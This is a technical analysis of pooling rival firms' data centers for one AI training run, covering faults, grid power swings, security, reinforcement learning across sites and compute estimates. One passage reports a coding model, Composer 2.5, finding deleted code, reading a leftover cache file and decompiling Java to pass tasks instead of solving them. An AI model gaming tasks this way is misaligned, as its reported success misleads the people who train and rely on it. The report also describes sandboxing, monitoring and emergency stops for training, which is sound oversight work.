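Even after engineers find the faulty machine, they may have to discard every step since the fault began. Google reduced this problem by repeating suspect calculations, as Meta does. Google also built self-tests into Ironwood's matrix units to find defective chips before they join a run.

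Separate learners protect much less against corruption than against crashes, because a corrupted learner keeps sending updates. If the learners exchanged every part of the model once every 24 steps, a wrong number could reach the shared model within minutes. Simple averaging with seven healthy learners would reduce a jump of 10 million only to a little over a million, so the synchronizer would have to check updates before using them.

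### Failures in a merged fleet

When fleets merge, their failure rates add up. Suppose one firm contributes 800,000 chips that each fail once every six years on average, and another contributes 200,000 that each fail once a year. The first fleet alone would have a failure about every four minutes. Together, they would have one every 95 seconds, 60 percent of them from the smaller fleet. If each failure stopped every chip for 20 seconds, the 200,000 chips would add only as much training as about 56,000 chips running without interruption. As a separate learner, the smaller fleet would lose 13 percent of its own time but wouldn't interrupt the larger one.

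The simple rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is untrue when a fibre is cut or a site is lost. In lockstep training, the run can't combine its gradients if a cut isolates a site. Elastic software could continue without that site, but both sides of the cut would have to agree on which one continues. Otherwise each might treat the other as failed and keep training, which would split the run into two different models. Meta's groups already use a shared service to agree on which of them are healthy. A ring of fibre like the one in Epoch AI's scenario would help, because after a single cut all the sites would still be connected through the rest of the ring.

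With Decoupled DiLoCo, an isolated site could rejoin after a short break with slightly outdated parameters. After a longer break, it would have to copy the parameters and optimizer state from another learner, a total of three numbers per model parameter. Google limits this recovery to 24 steps. For a model the size of Kimi K3, with five-second steps and 16 bits per number, the site would have to receive 16.8 TB in two minutes. That requires 1.1 Tbps, about three times the bandwidth of the regular exchanges.

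In Google's tests, training continued even when whole learners were lost. But if the lost site held the synchronizer, the run would probably have to restart from a checkpoint elsewhere.

Occasional site outages need not slow a run much. If each of eight equal sites were down for one hour a month, at different times, a run that stopped whenever a site was missing would lose 1.1 percent of its time. A run that continued on the other seven would lose 0.14 percent of its capacity, plus the time needed to reconfigure. Frequent chip failures cause much larger losses, although a long outage at the largest site would be serious.

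Other faults affect many identical machines at once. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 122 interruptions from devices attached to the servers' internal connections, a category that had been negligible before. A firmware bug that locked storage drives in read-only mode was partly responsible. Lablup's B200 cluster had compatibility problems at first because some software did not yet support the new GPUs. A mixed fleet would have more kinds of fault to diagnose, but a bug in the TPU software, for instance, would not stop learners running on Nvidia GPUs.

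Some faults appear only at full scale, and finding their cause can take several organisations. Five companies involved in Lablup's cluster, including the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean branch, shared their monitoring data to trace a storage bottleneck. It slowed training on 60 servers but had not appeared in tests on two to four. Lablup concluded that no single team could have found it.

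## Can sites with separate power supplies and owners run one job?

One of the main reasons to spread a training run over several sites is that few places on the American grid can supply several gigawatts to one customer. When Epoch AI searched for gas power plants with unused capacity, the largest it found had about 800 MW to spare. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and even the strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Ten 1 GW campuses in different regions are therefore easier to supply than one 10 GW campus. Firms that pooled their existing campuses would already have the grid connections they needed.

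### Spare capacity on the grid

Utilities build enough power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of this equipment is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) used nine years of hourly data from 22 grid operators, which serve 95 percent of US peak load, to estimate how much constant new demand could use this spare capacity. For each operator, they calculated how much demand new customers could add if they cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the highest past peak for the season.

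| Share of yearly energy given up | New demand the grid could supply | Hours per year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Epoch AI describes the 76 GW case as throttling GPUs for 22 hours a year, or 0.25 percent of the year. Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare* puts the same amount at 90 percent of one day. Both figures express the lost energy as if the data center shut down completely. The actual cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year. During those hours, a site would give up about a quarter of its power on average, and it could keep at least half in nearly 90 percent of them.

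No single region has enough slack for a very large project. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the area between New Jersey and Chicago, has 13.3 GW of the 76 GW, and its Midwestern neighbour MISO has 11.6 GW. Each of the other 20 regions has less than 8 GW.

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate. They left out the limits of transmission lines, which could make much of the slack unreachable, but they also left out the reserve capacity that operators keep above past peaks, which could add to it. How flexible data centers are is also in some doubt. *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that only 3 percent of global data center capacity could shift its power demand. Ember sees more potential in on-site generation and storage, which would let a site draw less from the grid while its chips kept training.

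### Why power demand rises and falls at every site together

In lockstep training, all chips draw close to their maximum power together while computing, and may fall close to idle power together while they wait for the gradient exchange. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warn in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

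An H100 draws 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle. Including losses in the power supply, the difference in draw from the grid is 667 watts, so the demand of 100,000 H100s can swing by 66.7 MW, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). This is the worst case, in which no communication overlaps with computation.

The frequency of the power swings can be more dangerous than their size. Distant parts of a power grid naturally oscillate against each other less than once per second, and nearby power plants do so about one to two and a half times per second. A load that rises and falls at the same rate can amplify these oscillations. Training steps that last one to ten seconds match the slower range, and Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation in a real H100 job between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. In January 2019, a faulty power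 plant in Florida caused growing oscillations with swings of about 200 MW, which stopped only when the plant went offline. Those oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a large training run could produce bigger swings.

Several sites can share one grid. The continental United States has three main grids, and Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia are both on the eastern one. A signal travels between them in a few milliseconds, so in a lockstep run with five-second steps, their power demand would rise and fall almost simultaneously. The combined demand of eight sites with 100,000 H100s each could swing by 530 MW. The effect on the grid would depend on where the sites were, but no local utility could see the whole pattern from its own meters.

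Low-communication training would reduce the combined swing because separate learners do not take their steps at the same moment. If the eight sites' timing were random, their swings would partly cancel, and the combined swing would typically be nearer 190 MW. Each site would still have to manage its own 67 MW swing.

Power demand also swings when one broken chip stops a lockstep run. It falls at every site within seconds and jumps again when training resumes. Power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise, according to NVIDIA. A run that failed every few minutes would need equipment or software to soften these changes, and slower restarts would add to the time lost.

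### Smoothing the swings

Engineers can smooth power demand by giving idle chips useless work, setting a minimum power draw for each chip, or storing energy near the chips. Choukse and colleagues examined all three, and Meta has since used the first on a large cluster. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which runs continuously and backs off when it detects that it is slowing the real work.

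| Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work started when activity drops (Microsoft) | Tests on GPUs | Under 5% of speed, extra energy, considerable CPU time |
| Filler work running all the time (Meta) | Region-scale training cluster | Under 3% of speed, extra energy |
| Power floor built into GB200 GPUs | Short GPU test, simulation of a real training job | 10.5% more energy in the simulation |
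| Energy storage in each rack | Simulation | Extra hardware, little wasted energy |

Meta's result is the most relevant because it comes from a real cluster, where filler work completely removed the power swings caused by training. Filler work also requires no new hardware. The GB200's power floor has a limited lifespan, and estimates of its length conflict. Choukse and colleagues consider that lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use.

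Utilities also set different limits on how much a site's power draw can vary. The GB200's minimum draw can be set no higher than 90 percent of its rated power, and short peaks can reach 110 percent, so a swing of about 20 percent remains. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the site would need another remedy. Each site in a pool could use a different method, as long as the batch was divided to account for any loss of speed.

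Some campuses may have no such equipment. Serving models to users does not cause similar power fluctuations, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A firm could therefore have built a campus for serving models without planning for these fluctuations. That campus might need changes before it could join a lockstep run, even if it had suitable chips and enough fibre.

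### What happens when one site has to use less power

Data center companies have begun to accept occasional power cuts in exchange for grid access. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to reduce demand by up to 1 GW at its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, when the grid needs relief. Meta's 150 MW data center has 83,000 GB200s, and at that ratio 1 GW supplies about 550,000 GPUs. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, said that another large company was still defending the old standard of 99.999 percent availability a year earlier, but "I don't think anybody's doing that now".

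Reducing power at one site can slow a run by much more than that site's share of the work would suggest. Suppose four sites with 100,000 GB200s each train in lockstep, and each step takes five seconds. One site lowers its GPUs' power limit from 1,200 to 900 watts. Ardestani and colleagues project that this saves 25 percent of GPU power and reduces speed by 12 percent. If every site keeps the same share of the batch, the capped site now takes 5.7 seconds, and the other three wait 0.7 seconds in every step. The whole run loses 12 percent of its speed, as if 48,000 GPUs had stopped.

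If the software moves some of the capped site's work to the others, all four can finish in about 5.15 seconds, and the run loses only 3 percent. Four separate learners would also lose 3 percent in total, without moving any work, because the capped learner completes 88 steps while the others each complete 100.

| Change at one of four equal sites | Lockstep, shares unchanged | Lockstep, shares adjusted | Four separate learners |
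|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs limited to 900 W | 12% of speed lost | 3% | 3% |
| Half the GPUs switched off | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Whole site switched off | Run stops | 25% | 25% |

(The table leaves out restart time and any effect on how well the model learns.)

Chips use less power while they wait, so if each site kept the same share of the work, a power cap in Georgia would also reduce demand in Wisconsin and create a new dip there in every step. Meta has seen the same effect inside a data center, where throttling some GPUs lowers the power use of others in the same job, so it spreads necessary cuts evenly over all the job's GPUs where it can. Spreading cuts evenly does not work across grids, because saving power in Wisconsin may not relieve an overloaded line in Georgia. The operator of a multi-site run would have to move data between sites instead.

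Power cuts at sites in different regions would also come at different times. Norris and colleagues estimate that 92 percent of the cuts at Arizona's largest utility would fall in summer, while 92 percent of those in California would fall in winter. If each of the four sites had 85 hours of cuts a year and the cuts never overlapped, one site would be short of power for 340 hours in total, or 3.9 percent of the year. If the run slowed by 12 percent during those hours, these planned cuts would reduce its yearly output by only 0.5 percent, even without adjusting the shares.

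Sudden power cuts are worse than announced ones because the software has no time to move work or save its state. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a power failure in one server during tests on clusters of at most 64 GPUs. Some GPUs ran more than four times slower, which disrupted the whole training pipeline. Firms pooling their sites would therefore want each utility to give notice of cuts, but data center companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

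### What rival owners would have to join

Two campuses with one owner usually share a network, software, staff and security rules. Rival firms would have to build or agree on most of this before starting a joint run.

| What the sites must share | Why one run needs it |
|---|---|
| Fibre | Gradients or parameters have to travel between the sites |
| Identity and access systems | Programs at one site have to prove that they may connect to machines at another |
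| Job scheduling | A lockstep run needs all its chips at once, so an owner can't reassign some without warning |
| Training data | Each site has to read a different part of the same dataset |
| Monitoring | Engineers have to compare the sites to find out which one is slowing the run |
| Training code | Every site has to train the same model in the same way |

Copying the data is probably the easiest of these tasks. At 4 bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens of text take up 400 TB, which a 1 Tbps link could transfer in less than an hour. Images and video take up much more space. The sites must also track which data each has used, especially if the software changes how the data is divided among them during the run.

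Universities have run into several of these problems when pooling their GPUs. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes firewalls that block incoming connections, and drivers and libraries that differ from site to site. An optimizer built for version 12.2 of Nvidia's CUDA software may fail on version 11.7, and mixing number formats can cause silent errors when the sites combine their gradients. Upgrades are slow to coordinate because each cluster also serves many unrelated research groups.

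Luo and colleagues got around the firewalls by using a central cloud server. Each site opens its own connection to the server, so no site has to accept a connection from another. They trained two small models this way, the larger with about a billion parameters. Large firms could instead build a private network and assign engineers to keep the software versions matched. But their clusters also serve other users, and each firm would have to prioritize the joint run over some of its own needs.

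Even sites with the same type of GPU can need different settings. In Nvidia's standard GB200 design, each GPU has 50 GB/s of bandwidth to other racks. Meta redesigned its servers to provide 100 GB/s, split each group of 72 GPUs across two racks instead of one, and set each GPU's power limit at 1,020 watts. Training code tuned for these machines would still run on another firm's GB200s, but engineers would probably have to change how it divides the model and schedules communication.

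### How long joining them would take

The fibre could take longest to set up. Epoch AI expects it to have a modest cost but to need complex permits for construction across several states. Where unused fibre already runs between two campuses, the firms would mainly need to install equipment at the ends and along the route, which would probably take months. A new route of hundreds of kilometres could take years. These are rough estimates that depend heavily on how close each campus is to an existing route.

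Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said in 2025 that the company's network between AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. A lockstep run with a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 190 Tbps between two campuses 2,000 km apart. Guthrie did not make clear whether the 400 terabits applied to one link or the whole network, but the capacity is at least in the right range. A rival's campus could perhaps join through a short new connection if one of Microsoft's routes passed nearby.

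AI companies do not publish how long they need to adapt a frontier training code to a new cluster. Several months seems a reasonable guess for a pool that used only Nvidia GPUs. Engineers would have to match the software across sites, measure each site's speed and repeat their tests on more and more chips, because some faults appear only at full scale. Porting the code to TPUs and Trainium would take longer. The firms could do much of this work while crews installed the fibre.

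### More copies of the model, and more ways to steal them

With data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them. If each site had, for illustration, an independent 2 percent chance of a leak per year, eight sites would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one. The risk grows with every site and every group of staff who have access. Low-communication training has the same weakness, and a central synchronizer would hold another copy.

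If pipeline parallelism split the model between sites, each site would hold only some of the layers, so a leak from one would expose only part of the model. But someone would still have to store complete checkpoints.

The links would also weaken a common defence against theft, which is to limit how much data can leave a site. The parameters of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. Stealing them through a connection limited to 1 Gbps would take more than 12 hours, and monitoring software might detect the transfer. A lockstep link of 190 Tbps could carry them in a quarter of a second, and the 370 Gbps link for low-communication training could do it in two minutes. The sites routinely send each other that much data, so a large transfer would not look suspicious.

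Each campus may hold its owner's other models, code and customer data as well as the joint model, and the link between campuses would give an attacker at one firm a possible route to all of it. Encryption would protect data from someone who tapped the fibre, but not from someone who controlled a machine at either end. The firms could reduce the risk by running the joint job on separate machines with their own network, but they would then be less able to move chips between that job and their other work.

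An attacker who controlled one site could also tamper with training. Checks for hardware faults might miss this, because the attacker could make changes small enough to resemble ordinary differences between sites.

At least one frontier developer, OpenAI, now wants its training to be isolated. After a series of incidents, it said in October 2026 that its frontier models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a policy of keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research. Monitoring automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and a separate system can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

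A private fibre link between two campuses would not by itself break a rule against internet access. But the combined network would be only as isolated as its least isolated site, so every owner would have to apply the same restrictions. Training over the public internet, as in the volunteer runs, would be much harder to reconcile with the rule. Luo and colleagues' cloud server would pose the same problem unless the firms moved it onto a private network.

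Distance would not prevent an emergency stop within 35 seconds, since a signal can cross the country in a fraction of a second, but the operator would need authority to stop jobs on every firm's machines. In lockstep training, stopping one site would soon halt the others, unless elastic software let them continue without it. Separate learners would keep running until each was sent its own stop command.

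### Renting from several clouds

The nearest precedent for pooling data centers with different owners is an AI company renting from several suppliers. OpenAI used Microsoft's supercomputers for GPT-4.5 and the Stargate data center for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gets computing power from both Amazon and Google, even though its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Direct competition therefore does not rule out hosting a rival's model.

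These companies have moved different models or jobs between suppliers, which is easier than spreading one run across them. Each supplier can keep its own network and repair schedule, and a problem at one doesn't stop a job at another.

Control is also simpler when a company rents computing capacity. The customer brings its own model, training code and data, and decides what runs. The supplier mainly keeps the machines working. If rival developers pooled their campuses, each would have its own training code and engineers, and they would have to choose one system or make several work together.

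A pool could avoid some of this by copying the rental arrangement, with a single operator running one training code on all the sites and the owners acting as its suppliers. The operator would still need the owners' help with the hardware. Choukse and colleagues note that even software for smoothing power demand requires close collaboration between cloud provider and customer, because the customer usually controls the GPUs directly while the provider deals with the utility. The operator would also need engineers who knew each firm's machines well, and most of them work for those firms.

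## Which stages of training can run on loosely connected sites?

Pretraining needs the fastest links between sites, because all copies of the model have to combine their gradients every few seconds. Later stages, especially reinforcement learning, can use much slower links. Epoch AI assumed pure pretraining in its 10-gigawatt scenario as a worst case. It expected a real project to use much of that compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites. Rival firms' data centers could contribute to one model in these ways without pretraining it together.

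### How training compute divides

The leading American firms do not publish how they divide their compute, but reinforcement learning has clearly become a large part of it. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved only through training done after pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but expected GPT-6 to take more than either.

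The highest public figure comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own Composer models. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic attributed about 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute to Cursor's own training. The other 15 percent went into Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from. However, Cursor's share includes some further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor is not typical because it started from another company's model.

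Research on how best to divide compute among training stages is inconclusive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 20 to 680 million parameters and found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining always gets the largest share, and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result comes from anything near the size of a frontier model.

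Reinforcement learning also takes up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, if reinforcement learning accounts for 30 percent of a run's arithmetic, it takes up 46 percent of the chip time.

### Generators and trainers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks that a program or another model can score, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. One group of chips, the generators, runs the current model and writes the attempts. Another group, the trainer, updates the model. In a simple version, the generators make eight attempts at each task and the trainer compares each score with the average. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The trainer then makes the tokens in those two attempts more likely, with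 a weight of 0.75, and the tokens in the other six less likely, with a weight of −0.25. The trainer sends the new parameters to the generators, and the cycle repeats.

Only the trainer's chips exchange gradients. The generators need no contact with each other, and generation takes most of the training time. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance, reports that it can take more than 90 percent. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, generation took 87 percent of each step, according to figures that *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites from another team.

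Attempts take little time to send, but new parameters are much larger. A billion tokens of attempts, at 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, come to 8 GB, which crosses a 100 Gbps link in less than a second. A trillion parameters, at one byte each, come to 1 TB, or 8 terabits, and take 80 seconds on the same link.

The 80-second transfer matters less when steps are longer. Kimi K2's steps took about 14,000 seconds, or almost four hours, so the transfer would add 0.6 percent even if every generator sat idle until it finished. Ye and colleagues describe updates every few minutes to tens of minutes, and with five-minute steps the same wait would add about 27 percent.

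| Work | What travels between sites | How often | Size for a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep pretraining | Gradients | Every few seconds | 2 TB |
| Reinforcement learning | New parameters one way, attempts the other | Every few minutes to hours | 1 to 2 TB, or a few GB if only changes travel |
| Synthetic data | Finished text | At any time | 4 TB per trillion tokens |
| Separate specialists | A whole model | Once at the start and once at the end | 2 TB each |

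### Sending new parameters

Inside a data center, an update takes seconds. Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a delay of about two seconds for models of several terabytes. Over longer distances, engineers have reduced the delay in two ways.

One approach is to send each version of the model across the slow link only once. ByteDance's TensorHub keeps a central list of which GPUs hold which version. A generator that needs the new version uses the list to find the best source, then copies the parameters directly from that GPU's memory. Once one group of generators in a distant data center has the new version, the other groups there copy it over the fast local network.

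Ye and colleagues tested this between two data centers with a 9-billion-parameter model, using 16 GPUs for training and eight for generation, on machines with 200 Gbps connections. With ByteDance's earlier system, every generating GPU fetched its own copy of the model over the link between the data centers and waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, the first two GPUs waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds. The time per training step fell from 68 seconds to 60. ByteDance uses TensorHub in production, but this test was very small.

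The other way is to send only the parameters that have changed. Reinforcement learning usually moves parameters in steps about a hundredth the size of those in pretraining, and most of these changes disappear when the trainer rounds the parameters to BF16 for the generators. BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart, so if the trainer's precise copy of a parameter moves from 300.0 to 300.3, the generators' copy stays at 300. Jiang and colleagues measured six open models and found that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the rounded values changed per step. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found 1 to 3 percent across several model families, and in its longer runs the share stayed below 1 percent for most of 800 steps.

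Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tried this between two AWS regions, where each machine could send or receive at most 5 Gbps. Moving a whole trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changes took 150 to 300 seconds, even though the researchers assumed that 3 to 5 percent of the values had changed, more than they had measured. This method is less useful on fast links. With 32 training GPUs and a connection faster than about 200 Gbps, working out the changes takes longer than sending everything. Firms that had already built a terabit link between their campuses could send the whole model instead.

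Ruan and colleagues used the same idea to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters across as many as four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. Sending an 8-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps link takes 128 seconds. Sending only the changes cut the data by a factor of 79, which reduces the transfer time to under two seconds. Training ran within 9 percent of the speed of an ideal single-site cluster. Because the pool included different Nvidia GPUs, their software gives each generator a number of tasks that suits its speed and connection.

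### A production run with several owners

Cursor has gone furthest in practice. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production run that used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four regions. Each processor cluster ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in which the model could edit and test code. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, operated the generators on clusters in the United States and Europe.

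These clusters had no direct connection to the trainer. After each step, the trainer uploaded its changes to the model to Amazon's cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. The changes came to a few gigabytes for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The generating clusters or the virtual machines went down partly or completely several times, but the training job kept running.

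This is the closest precedent for rival fleets contributing to one model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, pretrained the base model, Cursor trained it further, and Fireworks AI generated the attempts. None of them had to open its network to the others or agree on a schedule for repairs. Baseten now sells the same service, and its *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* advertises updates to independent clusters around the world in under 40 seconds, with generation paused for six of those seconds.

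### How old can a generator's copy be?

Generators would waste a lot of time if they stopped whenever the trainer was working, so most systems let them continue with the previous version of the model. The trainer therefore receives attempts from a slightly outdated model. The current model might make some of those attempts more often and others less, so without a correction the trainer would learn from the wrong mixture.

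The usual correction is to weight each token by a ratio:

*weight = probability under the trainer's current model ÷ probability under the generator's copy*

If the old copy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current model gives it 0.15, the token gets a weight of 1.5. This works while the two versions are close, but as they drift apart, some weights become very large and a few attempts dominate the update, so trainers usually cap the weights. *GEPO* (2025), a method designed for distant and unequal machines, keeps the weights steadier by using an average over a group of attempts instead of each attempt's own probability.

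A lag of one version seems safe. Ruan and colleagues designed their whole system around it and report no loss of accuracy. They argue that PrimeRL, a system from Prime Intellect, harms model quality by letting generators fall several versions behind, but PrimeRL competes with their own system. Larger lags are clearly possible, since Prime Intellect used globally distributed reinforcement learning for its INTELLECT-2 model in 2025. Fireworks AI says only that the copies in Cursor's runs were minutes out of date. How many versions a frontier model could tolerate is still uncertain and probably depends on how much each update changes the model.

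Distance adds little to the lag. At Kimi K2's pace, a generator one version behind is almost four hours out of date, and transfer adds only 80 seconds.

### When two chips disagree about a probability

Reinforcement learning has a problem that pretraining doesn't. The generator and the trainer both compute probabilities for the same text, but their results differ slightly, even with identical parameters, because they round differently. The trainer then treats the text as if its own model had written it, when it came from a slightly different one.

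Small errors compound over a long attempt. If the trainer's probability is 0.1 percent too high for every token, then after 1,000 tokens its probability for the whole attempt is 2.7 times what it should be. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but mixture-of-experts models make the errors larger. A tiny difference in rounding can send a token to another expert, which changes its probabilities much more than the rounding alone would.

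Cursor fixed this in several places. The generators record which experts they used for every token, and the trainer uses the same ones unless they look implausible by its own calculation. The trainer also runs its forward pass in the same 4-bit format as the generators. It can use a more precise format for the backward pass because only the trainer performs it. When Cursor used a fast approximation for division while converting numbers to 4 bits, training collapsed after roughly a hundred steps.

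Mixed fleets could have the same problem. In pretraining, Meta's models reached nearly the same loss on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, so rounding hardly mattered. But here, a difference in one arithmetic operation ruined a run, even though Cursor had chosen and programmed the hardware itself. Cursor's 4-bit format is a variant of Nvidia's NVFP4, so firms that generated attempts on TPUs or Trainium would probably have to use a format that all the chips handle well, such as BF16, and generate more slowly.

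Some difference would remain even then. The weights that correct for old copies can also correct for this difference, provided that the generator sends the probabilities it actually used. Recording which experts processed each token also helps, but it makes the attempts much larger. In a model with 60 expert layers and eight experts per token in each, the generator has to send 480 extra numbers per token, or nearly 1 KB. A billion tokens would then take up about 1 TB instead of 8 GB, about as much as the parameters sent the other way.

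The experiments whose hardware is public all used Nvidia GPUs for both training and generation. Jiang and colleagues trained on GB300s and generated on H100s, which are one generation older. Running the generators on TPUs should be much easier than a joint all-reduce, because generation is the same kind of work as serving users, and Anthropic already serves its Claude models on all three families of chip. But serving users tolerates small numerical differences that reinforcement learning may not.

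### Synthetic data

Synthetic data avoids even this problem. A fixed model writes text or tasks, and another model trains on them later. Training doesn't require the fixed model's token probabilities, so it doesn't matter which chip produced the text. A trillion tokens take up 4 TB and cross a 100 Gbps link in about five minutes. The generating site can work for weeks without contact and doesn't need a copy of the model being trained.

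Demand for such data is growing quickly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again so that the program's tests pass.

Not all of this work produces good data. Composer 2.5 sometimes found the deleted code instead of rewriting it. It once worked out the format of a leftover cache file that still contained a function's signature, and another time it decompiled Java files. Somebody has to find and remove tasks with such shortcuts, so ten times as many chips won't automatically produce ten times as much good data.

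### Training specialists separately

Firms could also train separate models and combine them at the end, which has recently become a common way to finish training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains, each with its own reinforcement learning, then taught a single model to imitate the specialists. This replaced a stage in which one model learned from a mixture of domains.

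The method is called on-policy distillation. The combined model, or student, writes its own answers. For each token, the specialist in that domain supplies its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student gets a correction for every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give it one score for an entire attempt.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, each with 250 billion parameters. In principle, twelve firms could each have trained one without exchanging anything during training. At 2 bytes per parameter, the twelve specialists would total 6 TB, which a 100 Gbps link could transfer in eight minutes.

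The final stage should run at one site because the specialists' output is so large. Solar's specialists supply a probability for every word in the vocabulary, not just the one the student chose. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and 2 bytes per probability, that is 400 KB for each token, or 400 TB for a billion tokens. Moving the specialists to the site takes far less data transfer than sending their probabilities. Solar's developers kept all twelve specialists in ordinary memory and loaded each onto the GPUs when it was needed.

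How well this works is only partly clear. DeepSeek used it for a flagship model, which is good evidence that it can compete with training on everything at once. But Solar's developers aimed only to match their specialists and deliberately gave up the chance to surpass them. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes how some domains can crowd out others, for instance because their answers are longer and so contribute more tokens to each update.

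The specialists also need to start from the same base model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines five specialists, all trained from the same Qwen model. They therefore share an architecture and a vocabulary, so the researchers could merge their parameters directly to give the student a better start before distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not merge their existing models this way. They would first have to agree on one base model and give every participant a copy.

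Separate training from the very beginning is supported by much less evidence. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) describes DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind experiment in which each piece of text takes one of 256 paths through a large model. Each path uses 150 million parameters, and together they outperformed an ordinary model with a billion. However, the paths share some layers, which the sites must use DiLoCo to keep synchronized, so DiPaCo is another form of low-communication pretraining, tested at a very small scale.

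### The base model still comes from one place

Rival firms could therefore contribute a lot to one model without pretraining it together. The firm with the best campus would pretrain the base model. The others could write synthetic data for it beforehand, then generate attempts at reinforcement learning tasks or train specialist models once it was ready. They could also run experiments, which need no link between sites.

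Reinforcement learning on the new model can't start until there is a base model to train, so during the months of pretraining the other fleets could help only with data and experiments. More reinforcement learning may not make up for a weak base model. In the experiments on models with 20 to 680 million parameters, starting reinforcement learning earlier, on a less trained model, gave worse results at small budgets, even though it left more compute for reinforcement learning.

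Cursor spread its reinforcement learning over three regions, but it is now pretraining its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2, a computing complex with the equivalent of a million H100s.

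## How much of the pooled compute could one run use?

Rival firms that pretrained a base model together would lose some of their combined computing power to waiting, failures and less efficient learning. If they trained in lockstep, they might keep about 70 percent of the total. They would then get more training done than the largest fleet could alone, unless that fleet was much bigger than the others or the others took too long to join.

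### A simple model

The useful compute of a joint run is roughly a product:

*useful compute = combined output × goodput × share of time not lost between fleets × learning efficiency*

A fleet's output is its number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and utilization, and the combined output is the sum across fleets. Fleets lose time when gradients cross slow links or one type of chip waits for another. Learning efficiency is the compute an ideal run would need to reach a given quality, divided by the compute the joint run needs.

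| Factor | Published result | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization of each fleet | 25% to 68%, depending on the chip | 1,024 chips in Apple's tests |
| Goodput | 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 | At least 17,920 TPUs |
| Speed kept over long links | 96% | 3,072 GPUs at sites 1,000 km apart |
| Speed kept when mixing chips | Usually 90% or more | 2,432 chips, but never GPUs with TPUs |
| Learning efficiency in lockstep | Falls as the batch grows | Batches of 100 million tokens |
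| Learning efficiency with four separate learners | About 91% | 10 billion parameters |

Only the goodput figure comes from a frontier run, though each firm knows its own utilization. Every factor is an extrapolation for a run on a million chips.

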